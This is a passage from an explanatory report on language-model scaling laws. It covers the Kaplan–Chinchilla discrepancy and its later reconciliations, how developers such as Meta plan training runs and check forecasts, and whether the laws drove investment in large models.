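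DeepMind's 2022 study showed that a learning-rate schedule much longer than the training run raises the loss. It did not show that this changes the best model size, and two later studies found that it has little effect on model size. A version of the schedule explanation still appears in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a text from October 2026, which attributes the 2020 result to measurements from early in training.

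Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed out that OpenAI's researchers had left embeddings out of their parameter counts. Embeddings are a tiny share of a large model's parameters but most of a very small model's. By Pearce and Song's approximation, a model with 1 million other parameters has about 4.7 million in its embeddings, and a model with 1 billion others has about 47 million. The second model is therefore 1,000 times the size of the first without embeddings, but only about 180 times the size with them. Leaving them out makes the best model size seem to grow faster than it does among small models like those in the 2020 study.

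Pearce and Song first tested the idea by simulation. They took DeepMind's formula, left embeddings out of the parameter and compute counts, and simulated 20 models across OpenAI's range of sizes. They then fitted a power law for how the best model size grows with compute. Its exponent was 0.74 with DeepMind's original constants and 0.78 with Epoch AI's, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They also trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same five models gave an exponent of 0.49 with every parameter counted and 0.74 with the embeddings left out. With different learning-rate schedules, the exponent for all parameters stayed between 0.46 and 0.49.

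Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, repeated the 2020 experiment at about its original scale. They copied its main settings and then corrected them one by one, using more than 900 training runs and models of 5 to 901 million parameters. These are their exponents for model size on one of two data sets; the other gave similar results.

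| Setting | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| Settings close to OpenAI's | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute of the final layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the batch size and learning rate for each model, with no gradual lowering | 0.50 |

The starting point is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88, then corrected for batch size to get 0.73. Porian and colleagues got 0.72 when they made a similar correction.

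The first correction was to count the computation in the network's last layer, which OpenAI's researchers had left out when they excluded the embedding table from the parameter count. Looking up a token's embedding takes almost no computation, but the last layer computes a score for every item in the vocabulary, and OpenAI's models probably used the same table for both. In the reproduction, leaving out the last layer missed about 10 percent of the compute in the larger models and about 90 percent in the smallest.

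The warmup in the 2020 study lasted 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model, which was often longer than the best run for a small model. Small models therefore had to train on too much text to get past the warmup, and after that their best amount of text grew only slowly. This made it look as though new compute should go almost entirely into model size. Porian and colleagues instead set the length of the warmup in tokens equal to the model's number of parameters.

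The last correction has a similar cause. OpenAI used batches of about half a million tokens for all its models, so a small model on a small compute budget received only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues chose batch sizes and learning rates to suit each model and reached DeepMind's exponent. The model size they predicted for Chinchilla's budget was within 15 percent of its actual size. They kept the learning rate constant during training. Lowering it during training improves the loss, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, but DeepMind's rule does not depend on doing so.

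The two explanations are compatible. In both, counting is the largest single cause, and Porian and colleagues add faults that Pearce and Song's tiny experiments could not show. All of these faults fade as models grow, which is a problem for the whole method because developers use scaling laws to learn about large models from small ones. The 2020 curves were smooth and fitted their data well, so a reader could not have told from their shape that the small models had distorted the slope.

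The same faults affected OpenAI's forecast of the loss. Pearce and Song traced its low exponent for compute, about 0.05, to small models, uncounted embeddings and a formula with no irreducible loss. At that exponent, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. With Epoch AI's constants the exponent is 0.178, and halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute. By the same constants, a run that divided Gopher's compute budget well between model size and data would have a loss of about 1.97 nats, of which only 0.16 is reducible, so halving the reducible part would lower the total by 4 percent.

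### Counting conventions in 2026

Results still depend on how parameters are counted. Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, studied networks whose units pass on only ones and zeros, somewhat as nerve cells fire or stay silent. They trained models at four budgets from 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations and fitted IsoFLOP profiles. The vocabulary tables held between 15 and 67 percent of the parameters. The exponent was 0.75 with both the input and output tables left out, 0.62 with the output table included, and 0.56 with both included. The same training runs can therefore support either OpenAI's rule or something close to DeepMind's.

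The study is small, and using only two of its four budgets gave an exponent of 0.45. Its best ratio of tokens to parameters, counting every parameter, was also far from 20, falling from 4.9 at the smallest budget to 3.5 at the largest. Even so, the fitted loss curve was accurate over a short extrapolation. It predicted a loss of 2.74 nats for a model trained with ten times the largest budget, and the actual loss was 2.76.

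DeepMind's own parameter counts were also unclear. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated the sizes of 50 of its models from their published dimensions, and every result differed from the reported figure, by up to 15.2 percent. Refitting the formula with the new counts still gave about 20 tokens per parameter. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying them all by the same factor changed the best ratio but left it roughly constant across compute budgets. Adding the same number of parameters to every model made the ratio rise or fall with the budget, because a fixed number is a much larger share of a small model than of a large one. Leaving out the embeddings has nearly the same effect, which helps explain why the way parameters were counted could change the 2020 advice so much.

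The IsoFLOP method, used by DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and others, also has a weakness. A valley of losses is exactly symmetrical only if α and β are equal. If they differ, a fitted parabola's lowest point lies slightly to one side of the true best size, and the error can be much larger when the trained models are not centered on that size. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the published data behind Llama 3, Meta's model of 405 billion parameters. They estimated that, for its budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the parabolas gave about 60 percent more tokens than fitting the full formula did. By their estimate, this would waste 6.5 percent of the compute, worth about $1.4 million (plausibly $0.4 million to $2.9 million). When they removed the badly centered runs and those that showed no clear valley, the two methods agreed almost exactly.

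## How do developers plan a training run from a scaling law?

Before training a large model, a developer usually trains many small ones at several compute budgets. It fits a scaling law to their losses, extends the curve to the full budget, and uses the result to choose the model's size, the amount of training text, and settings such as the learning rate. It then compares the large run's loss with the predicted loss.

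### Llama 3

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) documents the whole procedure. Meta had a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 66 times Gopher's. It first trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters at budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations. The researchers found the best model at each budget from IsoFLOP profiles, as DeepMind had done, and fitted a power law to the number of tokens that these best models had used:

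D = 0.29 × C^0.53

Extrapolating the law to the full compute budget gave a model with 402 billion parameters, trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. The largest of the small runs had used about 1/3,800 of that budget.

Meta's published constants, given above, yield only about 10.5 trillion tokens. An exponent of 0.538 would come close to Meta's figure, so rounding probably explains the gap, as it partly did for DeepMind's formula.

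A developer who followed the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would have trained a model with about 560 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens. Developers fit their own laws because the constants depend on the training text and the model's design. Czech and colleagues also think Meta's parabolas overstated the best number of tokens, which may explain part of the difference between Meta's law and the rule.

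Meta noticed that as the compute budget grew, the curve of loss against model size became flatter around its minimum, so a small departure from the best size would raise the loss only slightly. It chose to train a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens.

Meta also used small runs to help decide what the training text should contain. It trained several small models on each candidate mixture, forecast how a large model trained on that mixture would perform, and then tested the most promising mixture by training a larger model on it. About half of the final mixture was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent was code, and 8 percent was non-English text.

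### Paying for use as well as training

Meta trained its smaller models on more text than is compute-optimal, which developers call overtraining. It used about 15 trillion tokens for the model with 8 billion parameters, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Overtraining uses training compute inefficiently but produces a better model for the same running cost.

Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the training compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, fixed the loss and looked for the lowest compute over the model's lifetime, which is

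6ND + 2NU

where U is the number of tokens the model processes in use. Use takes 2 operations per parameter and token instead of 6 because it needs no backward pass.

Making the model 1 percent larger adds 1 percent to this whole total, since N multiplies both terms. Adding 1 percent more training text raises only the first term. If s is the share of lifetime compute that goes to training, then with DeepMind's formula for the loss the cheapest plan satisfies

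βB / D^β = s × αA / N^α

If nobody uses the model, s is 1 and the equation is DeepMind's condition for the best split. Heavy use makes s smaller, so the left side has to be smaller relative to the right, which means a smaller model and more text. Because s depends on D, the equation has no simple solution, and Sardana and colleagues solved it numerically.

In one example, a developer wants a model as good as a compute-optimal one with 13 billion parameters and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in use. A 7-billion-parameter model can reach the same loss with more training, which saves 1.7 × 10²² operations, or 17 percent of lifetime compute. The other figures below follow from that saving and the formula for lifetime compute.

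| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.6 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Training compute | 4.8 × 10²² | 5.5 × 10²² |
| Compute in use | 5.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Total | 10.0 × 10²² | 8.3 × 10²² |

Sardana and colleagues used DeepMind's original constants, which overestimate how much text a model needs. With Epoch AI's refitted constants, the same substitution would save about 28 percent.

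To do this calculation, developers have to guess before training how much people will use the model. The calculation also counts operations instead of money, and an operation costs more in use than in training. A model writes its answers one token at a time, which can leave a chip at about 1 percent of its capacity, compared with 40 to 60 percent in training. For a 70-billion-parameter model that processes 2 trillion tokens, the compute-optimal plan takes only 1.3 percent more operations than the plan with the fewest operations for a model of the same quality, but it costs 36 percent more than the cheapest plan.

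Overtraining works only if the loss keeps falling far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues tested this by training 47 models. They trained the smallest, with 150 million parameters, on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and its loss did not level off. But when they fitted DeepMind's formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated the benefit of more text in the longer runs. A developer who plans to overtrain a large model therefore needs to include some overtrained small models in the fit.

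Developers have since trained models on even more tokens per parameter. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that the Russian technology company Yandex trained on 17.5 trillion tokens. The model uses about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token, so its training data came to about 5,800 tokens per active parameter, or about 220 per total parameter.

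### Learning rate and batch size

The best learning rate and batch size change with scale, so some developers fit laws for them too, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in 2024 for its DeepSeek LLM models. *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle* (2025) lists DeepSeek's laws among several that predict these settings from model size, data or compute. It notes that in most studies, the best batch size grows with the amount of data.

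*Predictable Scale* (2025) gives one version with all its constants:

learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

batch size = 0.58 × D^0.571

Under these formulas, a model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the tokens, should have a learning rate about 60 percent lower and a batch 3.7 times as large. Researchers still disagree about the learning rate formula. In that formula, the best rate for a given model size rises with the number of training tokens, but other studies have found that it falls.

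The European project OpenEuroLLM tested scaling laws for learning rate and batch size on a 1.7-billion-parameter model that it had not used to fit them. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that the predictions missed the best learning rate by 37 percent on average and the best batch size by 22 percent. These errors are large compared with errors in predicting loss, but a model can often still train well with settings that are somewhat off.

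A predicted setting can also cause problems in the large run. Yandex's model has experts, which are parts that it switches on and off from token to token. When Yandex used the learning rate from its scaling laws, the experts' outputs grew unstably, and it had to add a penalty on those outputs to keep training stable.

### Checking the forecast

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss by fitting a power law with an irreducible term, L(C) = aC^b + c, to models trained by the same methods with at most 1/10,000 of the compute (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). It measured the loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The company made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results from it. OpenAI reported that the final loss matched the forecast with high accuracy, but it gave no figure for the error and did not disclose the model's size or compute.

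Leaving out the irreducible term can make such a forecast much less accurate. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) describes fits to five small models from Pythia, a family of open models. Without an irreducible term, the forecast for the 12-billion-parameter model was 0.5 nats too low. Adding the term cut the average error on larger models from 22 percent to 6 percent for one version of the family and to 10 percent for another.

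OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from a test called HumanEval. The researchers extrapolated from models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, assuming that the average of −log(pass rate) would fall as a power law in compute. They left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded their predictions before training ended. Most of the predictions were accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI wrote that such forecasts could improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment, and hoped that recording them before large runs would become common.

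Meta forecast Llama 3's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, in two steps. It first related training compute to the loss on the correct answers, using only the small models. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to the share of questions answered correctly, adding older Llama 2 models that had used more compute. The forecast extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute and slightly underestimated the final score. Later training makes finished products harder to forecast. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a study of thousands of released models, notes that two teams with the same budget can produce models with very different abilities.

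The open project Marin trained 81 small models with one recipe, at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. It used them to register a prediction of the final loss for a model of 25 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. That run took 10²³ operations, 333 times the largest budget used for the small models. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one of the small models, reports that the prediction was off by less than 0.2 percent.

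Forecasts from these runs depended heavily on the choice of formula. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods on the seven largest models in Marin's series. Marin's forecast missed by 0.018 nats on average. DeepMind's formula, fitted to the same 81 small runs, missed by 0.149 nats, about eight times as much. A machine-learning program that learned to correct that formula's errors missed by 0.009 nats.

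Developers can compare a large run with smaller ones before it finishes. Bergsma and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling with Collapse* that, with well-chosen settings, the loss curves of models of different sizes have the same shape once rescaled. A large run that departs from this shape probably has a fault, and the developer can look for it before spending the rest of the budget.

As with GPT-3, none of these checks shows that the developer chose the best size.

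### Comparing designs

By 2026 researchers routinely used scaling laws to compare model designs. Comparing two designs at one small size can mislead, because the design that does better there may do worse at large scale. Researchers therefore train each design at several sizes, called a scaling ladder, and compare the fitted curves. *ArchSpace* (2026) also tests the predictions by fixing the constants of the fit and then training models at larger budgets.

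In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) compared tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. They trained about 1,300 models with tokens of different average lengths, at compute budgets from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²¹ operations. For English, the best amount of text stayed close to 60 bytes per parameter (excluding embeddings), whatever the length of the tokens. That is about 13 tokens per parameter with Llama 3's tokenizer, which averages 4.57 bytes per token, and about 60 with one-character tokens.

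The rule of 20 tokens per parameter depends on a particular kind of tokenizer. Limisiewicz and colleagues advise developers who change tokenizers to hold the ratio of bytes to parameters constant instead. The best ratio also varies by language. At a budget of 10²⁰ operations, it was about 96 bytes per parameter for Russian, whose letters take more bytes to store than English letters.

Diffusion language models refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token after another. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) fitted IsoFLOP profiles for three kinds of diffusion model and a standard one. The diffusion models needed between 14 and 32 times as much compute as the standard model to reach the same loss, and their best size at a given compute budget was about half that of the standard model.

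*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies a similar fit to LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. For LLaDA's compute budget, the fit gives 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter would give a standard model about 30 billion parameters for the same budget, so the result agrees with the finding that diffusion models should be about half the size of standard models.

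Ranking these designs by loss alone would have led to a poor choice for some purposes. The diffusion model Duo needed 23 times as much compute as a standard model to reach the same loss. Yet when Sahoo and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter version of each and then trained both further on mathematics, Duo solved 65.8 percent of a set of school mathematics problems and the standard model solved 62.9 percent. Duo can also produce text faster. The loss reported for a diffusion model is usually only an upper bound on its true loss, and the bounds for different kinds of diffusion model are not directly comparable.

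### How far to trust small runs

Leshem Choshen, a researcher at MIT and IBM, said in MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* that scaling laws had become popular but "no one really tested how good they are". In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) collected results for 485 published models from about 40 families. They fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws, using smaller models to predict the performance of the largest model in each family.

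The lowest error the researchers typically obtained was about 4 percent of the loss. They did not expect to do much better, because repeated runs of the same model can differ by up to 3.5 percent due to their random starting points. They considered a law with up to 20 percent error still useful for many decisions, since published comparisons of training methods mostly report differences of 4 to 50 percent.

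But an error of 4 percent is too large for planning a budget. By Epoch AI's constants, a developer using a forecast with that error at Gopher's budget could not distinguish two runs whose compute differed fiftyfold. Marin's error of 0.2 percent corresponds to a difference of only about 15 percent in compute. Marin probably did better because it trained every model with one recipe, while Choshen and colleagues had to use whatever developers had published.

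Predictions also tend to be more accurate when the models used to fit the law are closer in size to the target model. In one test, Choshen and colleagues took part of the law from another model family and predicted the loss of OPT, a Meta model with 175 billion parameters. The error fell from 37 percent to 15 percent when they started from a model with 30 billion parameters instead of 8.7 billion. They recommend including larger models where possible, but also training several models, because one bad run can spoil a fit. Five is a good starting number, according to MIT EECS. Losses recorded partway through training also improve the fit, except for those from the first 10 billion tokens, which are too noisy.

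In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked how small the models used to fit a scaling law can be. Earlier work had found that laws fitted to models with fewer than about 100 million parameters were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no law. With 64 combinations, a law appeared but predicted poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

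Small models need more tuning than large ones because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of randomly chosen combinations of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. The extra runs take relatively little compute, since one run with a billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs with 4 million. The wider range of good settings at larger sizes also helps explain why rough predictions of the learning rate can be good enough for large models.

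Even well-tuned small models support only short extrapolations. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data and then spread apart, mainly because each sample gave a different estimate of the irreducible loss. This uncertainty affected a comparison of two transformer designs, one that rescales the numbers inside the network before each block and one that does so after. The "after" design appeared to win at sizes beyond those tested if each design had its own irreducible loss, but the "before" design stayed ahead if they shared one. Lourie and colleagues preferred "before" because it did better near the data and was easier to tune.

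A simpler extrapolation failed over an even smaller range of model sizes. When text is scarce, developers train a model on the same text several times, and *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) tests whether the best number of passes can be predicted from small models. A line through the best values for models of about 35 and 50 million parameters predicted 24 passes for a model of 80 million, but the best number in the experiment was 8.

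Small runs are least reliable for choosing training text. Models trained on the same text tend to have the same abilities when they have the same loss, but Lourie and colleagues warn that this stops being true when the text changes. Yandex compared texts as well as designs and found that loss on held-out text did not reliably predict how its models would rank on benchmarks. Some data augmentation methods also worked in short experiments but needed substantial revision before they helped in full training. To measure the effects of its choices, Yandex trained each candidate from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, more than DeepMind had used for Chinchilla.

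## Would the largest models have been built and paid for without the laws?

The largest models would probably have been built and paid for without the laws, though somewhat later and with more wasted compute. Models and budgets had already been growing fast for years when OpenAI published its scaling study in January 2020, and the largest surge of money came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Between those dates, the laws gave a few laboratories a reason to spend millions of dollars on a single training run before there was much of a market for the resulting model.

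### The case that the laws moved money

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued that scaling laws "de-risk" investment in large models. A developer can use a scaling law to calculate the cost of reaching a given loss before starting, and compare that cost with what the improvement is worth. A speculative research project, by contrast, takes an unknown amount of money and may produce nothing. Ganguli and colleagues expected scaling laws to make spending easier to justify inside large institutions.

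The comparison also requires a forecast of how much a model with a lower loss will earn. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that a developer can calculate the return when something of economic value improves smoothly as the loss falls. As an example, they tested language models of different sizes as recommendation systems, and the larger ones did better with very little training for the task. But a scaling law doesn't guarantee that a product will improve this way or that customers will pay for it.

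Ganguli and colleagues drew up a timeline of large models. About a year after GPT-3, a cluster of models with 100 to 530 billion parameters appeared from AI21 Labs in Israel; Baidu, Huawei and Inspur in China; Naver in South Korea; and DeepMind, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Ganguli and colleagues took this as a sign of strong economic incentives to build such models and strong prestige incentives to announce them. The timing is equally consistent with the influence of the laws and the influence of GPT-3, and several of these developers seem to have followed GPT-3's example more closely than the formula.

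Ganguli and colleagues worked at Anthropic, and several of them, including Kaplan and Amodei, had co-written the 2020 study. They were well placed to know how developers reasoned, but they also had a stake in their own discovery being seen as important. In their paper, they make an argument about incentives and do not document any particular decision to invest.

Anthropic's statement that the laws helped justify the expense is a recollection from 2023. The GPT-3 paper is better evidence because it dates from May 2020 and cites the scaling study as a reason to expect a larger model to perform better. It shows why the researchers wanted to build GPT-3, but not what persuaded OpenAI's management to pay for it.

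By 2025, executives were openly using the laws to argue for more investment. In his February essay "Three Observations", OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the scaling laws behind this were accurate over many orders of magnitude. He saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. Because returns diminish so steeply, his argument also depended on the economic value of intelligence rising much faster than intelligence itself, which loss curves don't measure.

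### What was already under way

The compute used to train AI models doubled about every two years from 1950 to 2010 and has doubled about every six months since, according to Our World in Data. It therefore grew roughly a million-fold in the ten years before OpenAI's study. The pace afterwards was much the same. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate of 4.1 times a year for notable models, which is also a doubling about every six months. If the laws had led to a sudden, large increase in funding, growth should have sped up after 2020.

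That argument is weaker than it looks, because a steady trend in compute requires steeply rising budgets. Our World in Data puts the doubling time for computing speed per dollar at about 2.5 years, so spending on the largest run has to roughly triple each year to keep compute on trend. In 2012, a graduate student trained AlexNet, a leading image classifier, for a few thousand dollars. GPT-3 cost several million. If spending tripled each year, a run that cost $5 million in 2020 would cost more than $1 billion in 2025. A laboratory can risk a few thousand dollars without a forecast of the results, but a board will want one before it approves a hundred million. The laws may have kept an old trend going when it would otherwise have stalled, in which case the growth rate of compute would not have changed.

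Some people thought AI development needed spending on this scale before the laws were known. In a December 2018 email, which OpenAI published during its legal dispute with him, Elon Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they needed billions of dollars a year to compete with Google. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, six months before the scaling study was published. Microsoft may have seen early results, since OpenAI's researchers were already working on the laws that year.

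Models were also growing quickly. OpenAI's first GPT, in 2018, had about 117 million parameters, and GPT-2, in 2019, had 1.5 billion. Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion in February 2020, weeks after OpenAI's study, so it must have planned the model before the study came out. Model size had already grown about tenfold twice before GPT-3 increased it tenfold again.

If OpenAI had never fitted its curves, another group would probably have done so within a few years. Ganguli and colleagues credit Baidu's researchers with noticing the pattern first, and a later group with relating error to both model size and data before OpenAI did. The experiments were also small enough for other laboratories to run, as Porian and colleagues later showed by reproducing them.

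Baidu's case also shows that a scaling law may do little on its own to get a large model built. Its researchers had their power laws in 2017, yet Baidu released its own GPT-3-scale model, Ernie 3.0 Titan, only after GPT-3 had shown what such a model could do. One reason may be that the 2017 exponents for language implied such slow improvement. OpenAI had the transformer, evidence about compute as well as data, and managers willing to act on that evidence.

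Google had even less reason to wait, since its researchers had invented the transformer and its sister company DeepMind had corrected the scaling laws by March 2022. But Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes Google as being surprised when OpenAI turned these technologies into ChatGPT, before putting massive effort into its Gemini models. Google had already trained very large models, so the laws, or the example of GPT-3, were enough to justify research on that scale, but it took ChatGPT's success to make AI a priority for the whole company.

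Second Thoughts also explains why the money could have such a quick effect. Before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could shift production toward AI chips. There was a vast amount of digital text to train on, and most office work already took place on computers. None of these conditions depended on a scaling law. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022.

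The laws seem to have mattered most between 2019 and 2022, when large models had few customers and companies had to justify spending on them with forecasts rather than revenue. After ChatGPT, investors could look at an existing product, but they still needed some reason to believe that more spending would produce a better one.

### What the 2022 correction was worth

The value of DeepMind's correction is easier to estimate than the laws' effect on investors. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that switching from OpenAI's 2020 rule to DeepMind's reduces the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 at the scale of PaLM. PaLM is a Google model from 2022 with 540 billion parameters.

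An analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 found that better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of this research, estimates that the correction to the scaling laws was worth 8 to 16 months of such progress, enough to cut the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 4.

The number of months is less certain than the range suggests. Ho and colleagues' 95 percent interval for the halving time ran from 5 to 14 months, which would put the correction between 5 and 28 months. The version they later published at the NeurIPS conference gave a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months, which would put the correction between 2 and 44 months.

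Gundlach and colleagues instead assumed that DeepMind's law was true and calculated how much compute developers would have wasted by following the 2020 rule. For a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, they found that correcting the rule improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7. All the gains they could account for between 2012 and 2023 came to a factor of 3,360. Because these gains multiply, their shares are usually calculated with logarithms, which gives the correction about 16 percent of the total (ln 3.7 / ln 3,360 ≈ 0.16). The change from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers accounts for 72 percent.

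Changing the ratio of model size to data, which required no new kind of network, is the second-largest item in Gundlach and colleagues' account. But they acknowledge that nobody knows which rule many developers were using, so 3.7 is what developers would have lost by following the 2020 rule and may not be what they actually lost.

For models with published sizes, the loss can be estimated without guessing what rule the developers used to choose those sizes. The table below applies Epoch AI's refit of DeepMind's formula to the numbers of parameters and tokens that four developers used. It shows how much compute would have reached the same loss if divided well between parameters and tokens, then converts the saving to months using the eight-month halving time.

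| Model | Compute used (operations) | Compute needed with the best split | Possible saving | Months of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.6 times | 6 |
| Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 2.0 times | 8 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.9 × 10²³ | 2.9 times | 12 |
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 times | 6 |

These savings are smaller than the factor of 4 that Ho and colleagues calculated for PaLM's scale. The estimates are rough because the refit's constants are uncertain, but they suggest that the mistaken rule held the models of 2020 to 2022 back by six months to a year of progress.

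The mistake would have wasted more compute as budgets grew. If Meta had started from GPT-3 and applied the 2020 exponents to Llama 3's budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, it would have built a model with about 5.8 trillion parameters and trained it on only 1.1 trillion tokens. By the same formula, a run with a better balance of parameters and tokens could have matched that model with about a fifth of the compute. The larger model would also have been far more expensive to run. Ho and colleagues remark in a footnote that OpenAI would probably not have trained GPT-4 without a better understanding of scaling laws. They give no evidence, but it is plausible that the old rule would have discouraged some of the largest runs, since it required about five times as much compute for the same result.

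Other differences between models can outweigh the correction. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on an online forum, compares the Gopher family of models with Cerebras-GPT, a later family that followed DeepMind's rule. The Gopher models reached the same scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, with roughly a tenth of the compute. One test is weak evidence, but a tenfold difference in favor of the models that did not follow the rule shows that good proportions do not make up for weaknesses elsewhere, such as in the training text.

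### Less compute than expected

In December 2026, Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many took far less, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. In his article "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier", Kaplan wrote that these included some models that advanced the frontier, and that outside estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high. He also wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years.

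The largest training run that Our World in Data listed in January 2025 took 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If that figure had kept doubling every six months, it would reach 8 × 10²⁶ by January 2027. Most of Anthropic's models for 2026 used less than an eighth of that. Anthropic seems to have expected faster growth. In a note that Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used less than 10²⁶ operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger.

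Kaplan's statement appears to conflict with Ho and colleagues, who attributed 60 to 95 percent of the gains to more compute and data and the rest to algorithms. But their study covered only the years 2012 to 2023 and measured only how well the models predict text. Much of the later progress came from steps after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began improving again with GPT-5.3.

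More recent estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than Ho and colleagues' threefold annual gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale of capability, estimates a gain of about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025 by tracking the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute. That method includes training after pretraining, and it measures how quickly others can match an existing level, which is usually easier than reaching it first.

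Smaller models can also depend on larger ones that customers never see. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* observed that the leading laboratories had been releasing better small models for a year but no dramatically better large ones. It cited a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and used it to improve the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of releasing it. This made economic sense because Anthropic charged $75 per million tokens of output from its earlier large model and $15 from the mid-sized one. The compute used to train a released model can therefore be only part of the compute needed to produce it.

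Even so, investment has kept growing. Anthropic has raised $141.1 billion since its founding, according to the prospectus it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, as reported in Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. It spent $7.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025 and almost $9 billion in the first half of 2026. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* puts its commitments to buy more computing capacity at $475 billion over the next decade, while Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts them at roughly $800 billion. The figures may cover different agreements.

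Training Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, less than 1 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in 2025. Most of the rest presumably went to serving customers, running experiments and training other models. A law that gives the best model size for one large training run explains little of that spending directly. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop its successors.

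Kaplan's disclosure weakens the idea that the laws were a plan for building ever larger models, but they are no less useful to builders, who also use scaling curves to choose between designs.

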